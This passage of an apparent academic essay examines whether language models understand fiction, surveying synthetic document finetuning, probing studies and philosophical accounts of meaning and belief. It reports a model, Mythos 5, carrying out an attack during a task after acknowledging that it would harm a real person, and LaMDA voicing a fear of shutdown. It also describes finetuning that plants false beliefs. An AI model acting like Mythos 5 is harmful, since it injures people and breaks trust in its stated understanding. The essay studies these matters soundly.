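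Ordinary pretraining can do without such a filter because its text is varied. Plenty of other text treats Hogwarts as fictional, and accurate recipes far outnumber those that give the wrong temperature. In the simplified model, these documents keep the value of *a* low. Synthetic document finetuning leaves most of them out and repeats one claim thousands of times in the style of factual writing. Sutradhar and Roger also used an editing step to remove hedging and any hint of the real fact.

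The timing also differs, because a model is normally trained on novels before post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant. Nutter and colleagues came closer to this order by training the base version of Qwen3-14B on a mixture of the Nexus Research documents and ordinary educational text, then post-training it themselves. The resulting model rated the company and its assistant about 95 per cent likely to be real. It rated unrelated made-up things only 5 percentage points more likely to be real than a model trained without the documents did.

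That experiment changed both the order of training and the mixture of text, so it can't show which protected the model. Grafting suggests that the order matters apart from the mixture, since it used the same documents as the usual method and changed only the model that learned from them.

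## Whether separating fact from fiction amounts to understanding it

A model could answer every question about Hogwarts correctly and still not understand what fiction is. Some critics think a system trained on text can't understand anything, in which case better test scores wouldn't be evidence of understanding. Defenders reply that the critics hold models to a higher standard than people. Much of the dispute is about what understanding requires, so experiments alone can't settle it.

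### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker uses the expression to get across. On their account, understanding an expression means working out that intent. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. The intent always concerns something outside language, but this can be a hypothetical world in the speaker's mind, so the definition covers novelists too.

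Their argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning relates language to something outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text receives only form.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to recover what it relates to.
4. Therefore such a system can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller support the third premise, the controversial one, with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus with a gift for statistics taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and takes one speaker's place. It handles small talk well. But when the other speaker describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can only offer vague praise, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it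 can't help.

Bender and Koller gave the question about the bear to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller could reply that many people have written about bears, and that a useful answer doesn't prove understanding. But they predicted that the octopus's language would eventually diverge from that of someone who understands, and such divergence is getting harder to find in models.

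Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, question the third premise on the grounds that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produced the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They describe a network called Othello-GPT that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the rules or any picture of the board. Probes could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and when researchers edited those activations, its next moves changed to suit the edited board. The network had recovered the state of the board, which its training text never described. But Othello is a small, closed system in which the moves completely determine the board, while a text about coconuts leaves a lot unsaid.

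The argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data includes more than linguistic form, such as labels showing that one sentence follows from another. Post-training, in which people rank a model's answers, arguably also adds more than form, so the argument applies most clearly to base models.

### Patterns without experience

*Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, by Durt, Froese and Fuchs, rejects the sharp division between form and meaning. Following Wittgenstein, they hold that meaning comes from the way a community uses language. Written text preserves part of that use, so a statistical model of text captures part of meaning. They still deny that models understand, for a different reason:

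1. People use language as part of a life full of experience, and this leaves patterns in what they write.
2. A model can recombine these patterns into text that makes sense to readers, without any experience of its own.
3. This explains the model's fluent text better than the supposition that it understands.
4. Therefore fluent text gives us no good reason to think that a model understands.

Durt and colleagues asked GPT-3 a survey question about the Covid pandemic. GPT-3 described feeling more anxious and having intrusive thoughts about the virus, which it called "strange and unfamiliar". The answer could easily have come from a person. They also discuss LaMDA, a Google model that told an engineer it had a very deep fear of being shut down, which led him to conclude that it was sentient. They trace the line to a science fiction cliché, best known from the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: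 A Space Odyssey*. If they are right, LaMDA presented a line from fiction as a fact about itself, and the engineer believed it. Durt and colleagues compare such a model to an empty, electronically driven glove that moves as if it had a hand inside.

This conclusion is weaker than Bender and Koller's, because it removes one reason for crediting models with understanding but doesn't show that they lack it. It also concerns the text a model produces, while much of the evidence about fact and fiction comes from activations. To recombine patterns well, a model may have to work out a lot about what the text describes. Lepori and colleagues found activations that closely matched people's judgements of whether someone could clean a cloud, when the probability of the sentence hardly helped predict those judgements. The more a model works out in this way, the less clear it is that recombining patterns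 is an alternative to understanding.

### The idea of being wrong

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that having beliefs requires knowing that beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket, and then finds the pocket empty. If he is surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed and how things are. Applied to language models, the argument is:

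1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the idea that a belief can be true or false.
2. To have that idea, it must distinguish how things seem to it from how they are.
3. It can draw that distinction only by communicating with others about things that they both respond to.
4. A language model doesn't share a world with anyone in this way.
5. Therefore a language model has no beliefs, including beliefs about what is fictional.

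Davidson supported the third premise with an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could see an object's direction but not its distance, and would need a second viewpoint to locate it. Davidson thought that a creature similarly needs someone else's reactions to establish that it is responding to an object in the world. He admitted that the analogy was not a proof.

Many philosophers reject the first premise because it denies beliefs to dogs and babies. But the rest of the argument still matters for fiction. A dog may be able to believe that a cat is up a tree without having the concept of error, but it is much harder to see how anyone could have the concept of fiction without understanding that describing something doesn't make it so.

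The fourth premise is open to doubt. When a user and a chatbot try to fix a computer program together, both respond to the same error message, and the program fails regardless of what either expected. They therefore share a world, though a small one. Models also apply the idea of error to other people fairly well, but not consistently. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, they had trouble with users' own false beliefs.

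### How a model's words could refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer the objection that a model only receives strings of symbols. They imagine that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

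Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. His only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel better, but his message is still about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with Kripke and Putnam's theory that a word's history determines what it refers to. A model's training text consists of words that have such histories. If the model belongs to the speech community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.

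Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether it does belong, which is the difficult part. Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use a name as others do, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement against them. They respond that children use names successfully without thinking about linguistic communities, so the intention can't be very sophisticated, but they leave open whether a model can have even a simple one.

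Millière and Buckner describe several ways around the problem. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to continue past usage. Pepp argues that no intention is needed and that mechanical repetition can pass on a name. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to libraries, whose books mean something because people wrote them. Mallory accepts that the outputs are literally meaningless but suggests that readers play a game of make-believe in which the outputs have meaning. A chatbot's reply would then be a prop in Walton's sense, and even its true statements about Paris would be part of a useful fiction.

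This theory of reference doesn't require speakers to know which names are fictional. The history of the name "Peano" leads back to a man, while the history of "Frodo" leads back to Tolkien inventing a character. This difference doesn't depend on what the speaker believes, so someone could use the name "Frodo" all their life and think that Frodo was a medieval traveller. The theory may show that a model's words refer to things, but understanding the difference between fact and fiction also requires knowing which names belong to real people.

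### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, is relevant to that second requirement. On this view, a model that connects "Frodo" with Tolkien, with novels and with never having existed, and draws the right conclusions, would have at least part of the concept of a fictional person.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe evidence that models learn such relations. In one study, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros that each contained a single 1, and asked where the 1 was. After seeing examples of only some directions, such as north and east, the model could also answer for south and west. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate, so a few examples were enough for it to apply all of them to the grids.

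In a study closer to the case of fiction, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as mops. In one, a woman ties cloth to a stick to wipe up a spill, and someone else later uses it. The researchers changed what the object was made for, its shape, or how the second person used it, and asked whether it was a mop. As with people, every factor affected GPT-4's answers, but the maker's purpose mattered less than the object's shape and use.

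With fiction, the author's purpose should matter much more. Tacitus made up speeches, but he was writing history. Researchers could give a model the same passage twice, saying once that it was meant as history and once that it was meant as a novel, and check whether the model's judgement changes. They could also ask what would count as a mistake in each case. A model that gave the same answers both times would have learned the typical features of fiction, but not that the author's purpose is what makes a text fiction.

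Millière and Buckner raise the deeper objection that a model might reproduce the pattern of people's inferences without being bound by the rules of inference. Someone who calls a book a novel, for example, ought not to cite it as evidence, but a model might have no such obligation. This matters if Brandom is right that commitments are part of having a concept, but not if reliably drawing the right conclusions is enough.

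### Beliefs that explain behaviour

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that beliefs require internal representations and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence that language models have such representations is strong, because activations carry information about the world, affect what the model does, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. They are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, because a model's answers can vary so much with the prompt that goals and beliefs may not be the best explanation of them.

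*AI Wellbeing* (2025) draws a more confident conclusion about language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act. It concludes that many accounts of belief imply that these agents can have beliefs. Millière and Buckner also describe an argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever that people say, and mean literally, that a chatbot answered their question. Answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the chatbot answered should accept that it has them. A sceptic can deny that people mean it literally.

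Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, take a pragmatic view of attributing beliefs to a model. Nobody directly observes another person's beliefs. If a woman is running towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, and can then predict that she will wave to the driver without knowing anything about her brain. Van Dijk and colleagues think that people can have the same justification for attributing beliefs to a model. This isn't always useful with a complex machine, since physics is a better guide to landing a rover on Mars. Scientists may also reasonably refuse to do it, because they want their descriptions to fit other theories, including those that connect mental states with the brain.

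By this standard, we can say that a model knows Frodo is fictional if saying so helps to predict what it will do. It predicts very well how Qwen3-8B answers a direct question. The same kind of attribution failed badly with Mythos 5, which acknowledged when asked that an attack would harm a real person and then attacked anyway during a task. An observer who credited it with understanding because of its answers would have wrongly predicted that it would not attack. The pragmatic view therefore supports saying that models understand the distinction in some situations and not in others. Many philosophers would find this unsatisfying, because they think that understanding is a fact about the model, whether or not the description is useful to anyone else.

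### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for beliefs inside the model. Researchers can't pay a model to bet on its beliefs, as they can a person, but they can read and edit every number it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

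The standards were designed for representations of truth. To separate fact from fiction, a model has to represent both whether a claim is correct according to its source and whether that source describes the real world. These two representations do not meet the standards equally well.

**Accuracy** requires the representation to be right about things the model should have learned. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for true beliefs rather than just reasonable ones, because true beliefs better explain a model's success and are easier to check. The drawback is that test statements must be uncontroversial, so truth will coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. "Hogwarts is fictional", for example, is both true and widely repeated. Qwen3-8B separated known fiction from real things almost perfectly when asked, so its answers meet this standard for famous names. Truth probes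 on two other models showed a much smaller gap between real and made-up things.

**Coherence** requires a model's beliefs to fit together. If it represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The representation should also extend to combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model should treat it as one or the other.

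Fiction requires a looser version of this standard, because truth in a story has gaps. A good representation of truth in Tolkien's novel should give a low score both to "Frodo has an odd number of hairs on his feet" and to "Frodo has an even number", though this would be incoherent for claims about the real world. Researchers have not tested models on such gaps. Models meet the standard in part, since probes in later layers work on ordinary statements containing "not", but Nutter and colleagues found that some wordings of the question about what is real removed the separation almost entirely.

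**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because a probe that worked only for cities would be little help with anything else. Truth probes fitted on facts also worked on claims about superheroes, so a model's representation of correctness according to a source seems fairly uniform. There is less evidence of a uniform signal for whether the source is fiction. The classifier by Ardoin and colleagues separated well-known things from invented ones across several categories, but the invented things were also unfamiliar.

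**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then chooses the newspaper, the representation was guiding its choice. For fiction, researchers could shift a model's representation of athelas from fictional to real and see whether it starts to recommend the plant for cuts. No one has run such an experiment yet. Steering along the general truth direction had only a small effect on factual answers, while steering along the "unknown" direction found by Ferrando and colleagues strongly affected whether a model declined to answer.

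It is hard to measure how well a model uses its knowledge of what is true, because that depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a liar as well as an honest speaker. True beliefs also help a storyteller, who needs to know how horses behave to write convincingly about unicorns. A model that says false things in a story may therefore be using its knowledge of what is true very well.

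Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time, but suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. Gemma's scores for questions about chakras reversed during a conversation, while those for basic science held steady, so its representation would meet that requirement only for some subjects.

### Applying the five tests

The standards concern beliefs, and having beliefs about novels is not quite the same as having the concept FICTION. The accounts of concepts suggested five tests for having the concept.

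Models partly pass the test of sorting new cases. They treat most invented names as unreal, but possibly because they don't recognise them. Famous characters can't be used for this test because they aren't new to the models. Believable novels that a model hasn't encountered and true reports that sound invented are harder to sort, and researchers haven't tested models on a matched set of these.

No one has tested whether models can combine the concept FICTION with other concepts. Chatbots can easily write that a historian mistook a novel for a diary, but a proper test would check whether a model can infer the consequences, for instance that the historian may cite invented events as evidence. Success would not be surprising, since the most advanced models can already report what one character thinks another believes.

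The evidence on inference is mixed, so models partly meet this test. A story about people living inside the sun hardly changed how Gemma's activations represented related facts. But in experiments by Dies and colleagues, lists of fictional statements disrupted models' judgements about real cities, and Mythos 5 didn't act on information it had.

Models partly meet the test of responding to correction within a conversation, where they can use a notice that a document is invented. They often fail it during training because they don't use such a notice. The effects of training can also spread too far, as they did with Harry Potter. A person who learned that one memoir was made up wouldn't normally start to doubt honest memoirs or believe in wizards.

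Whether a model's concept refers to fiction, rather than to dramatic scenes or unfamiliar names, depends on the theory of reference. If membership in a linguistic community is enough, the word "fiction" in a chatbot's reply means what it means to everyone else. If reference depends on what learning selected an internal state to do, post-training matters. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that human feedback selects internal states for their contribution to accurate answers. A post-trained model that presented Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as real rules would then be wrong by the standard used to train it, while a base model that did the same might have predicted its text perfectly. Post-trained models therefore have a better claim to meet this test, but the claim is incomplete because nobody has identified the state that is supposed to refer to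 fiction.

### The culture's concept or a record of it

A dictionary defines fiction, and a library catalogue sorts thousands of books into fiction and non-fiction, but neither has the concept of fiction. Someone who accepts Lederman and Mahowald's comparison with libraries might say a language model is a much larger record of the same kind.

But unlike a catalogue, a model can classify a book that no librarian has entered. It can also explain its choice and revise it when given more information about the author. Inheriting its categories doesn't count against it. Kuhn's Johnny didn't invent the difference between swans and geese, but people would still say that he has the concepts once he can use them without his father's help.

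A more important difference is that Johnny learned to classify as a member of one community. The secular and religious children in the study by Corriveau and colleagues disagreed about whether the people in Bible stories were real, but each child gave an answer. A language model learns from the writing of both secular and religious people. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that models may belong to many speech communities at once, which could leave it indeterminate what their words refer to, though they note that people also belong to several. A model that calls a miracle story history in one conversation and legend in another may have learned both classifications very well without holding either view itself.

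Members of a community can also change its concepts, as readers gradually did with science fiction. A model's weights preserve how people used concepts in the period its training text covers. The model can follow a change that someone explains in the prompt, but it loses the explanation when the conversation ends unless a developer stores it. People read and repeat what chatbots write, so models may already influence how a community uses its words, though they aren't accountable for that influence as a reviewer or a historian is.

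"Record" is too weak a word for what a model has, because a model can apply the culture's concept to new cases. It seems fairer to say that a model has learned to use the concept without fully taking part in the practice that maintains it. A follower of Brandom will say that this falls short of having the concept, while a pattern theorist may say that it is enough.

### Learning from other people's words

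Most people know about Roman emperors and the distance to the Moon only from teachers and books. They believe what these sources tell them, much as Luke believed the sentence about Peano. If learning from testimony ruled out understanding, people would understand very little history or science.

Mandelkern and Linzen extend the comparison by imagining Izzy, a man who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" at the right moments, most people would accept that he meant it. But Izzy has a human brain and a body that he wants to get out of the chamber, and these may influence our intuition.

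Critics think human testimony rests on something models don't have. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt discusses the computer scientist Christopher Manning's example of someone who has never come across a shehnai but can learn part of the word's meaning from being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Manning takes this to show that relations between words can supply meaning. Durt replies that the explanation works only because the listener already knows something about music and instruments. Even a baby understands some of what people around it are doing before it learns any words. Durt argues that a model has only co-text, the words around a word, while people also have the wider context of their lives.

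Research on children gives this some support. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and studies suggesting that toddlers learn words best when they and an adult are paying attention to the same thing. But these studies show how children learn, and a machine might reach a similar result in a different way. Goldstein and Levinstein add that many newer models process images as well as text. Durt would answer that an image reaches the model as more symbols to relate to other symbols. That argument might also count against human understanding, because signals from the eye reach the brain as patterns of activity.

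The concept of fiction is unusual because people can't learn most of it through perception. Children learn that Frodo is fictional from parents, book covers and conversations, and a model learns it from similar sources in written form. In how they learn about fiction, people and models seem to differ in degree, with people getting more personal correction and models getting far more text.

Understanding the difference also requires an idea of what is real. A boy who pretends that a tree stump is a bear can touch the stump, and he knows it will still be there when the game ends. His idea of reality comes partly from contact with things that stay the same whatever he imagines. A base model has only descriptions of such contact. If the contact itself is necessary for grasping what "real" means, people and base models differ in kind. Systems that run programs, use instruments and receive feedback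 on their errors have a limited form of it, so the difference may be shrinking.

### Understanding and experience

None of these arguments settles whether a model has experiences. A model could meet all four standards for belief and pass all five tests for the concept of fiction without experiencing anything, while a newborn baby presumably feels hunger and has no concept of fiction.

Durt and colleagues come closest to connecting the two questions, since they think human understanding is closely connected to experience. But their evidence about GPT-3 and LaMDA shows only that convincing talk of experience doesn't require experience, not that the models lack it. For the same reason, a model's statements about its experience can't settle the matter. Gemma's answers about whether it has qualia changed during a conversation, and its training text includes many stories about machines that become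 conscious.

According to Millière and Buckner, 67 per cent of US adults in one survey attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, while philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of these researchers think that consciousness depends on biology. Others think that a machine could be conscious but that language models lack features required by leading theories, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state. These reasons concern how a system is built, so they would apply whether or not a model could tell fact from fiction.
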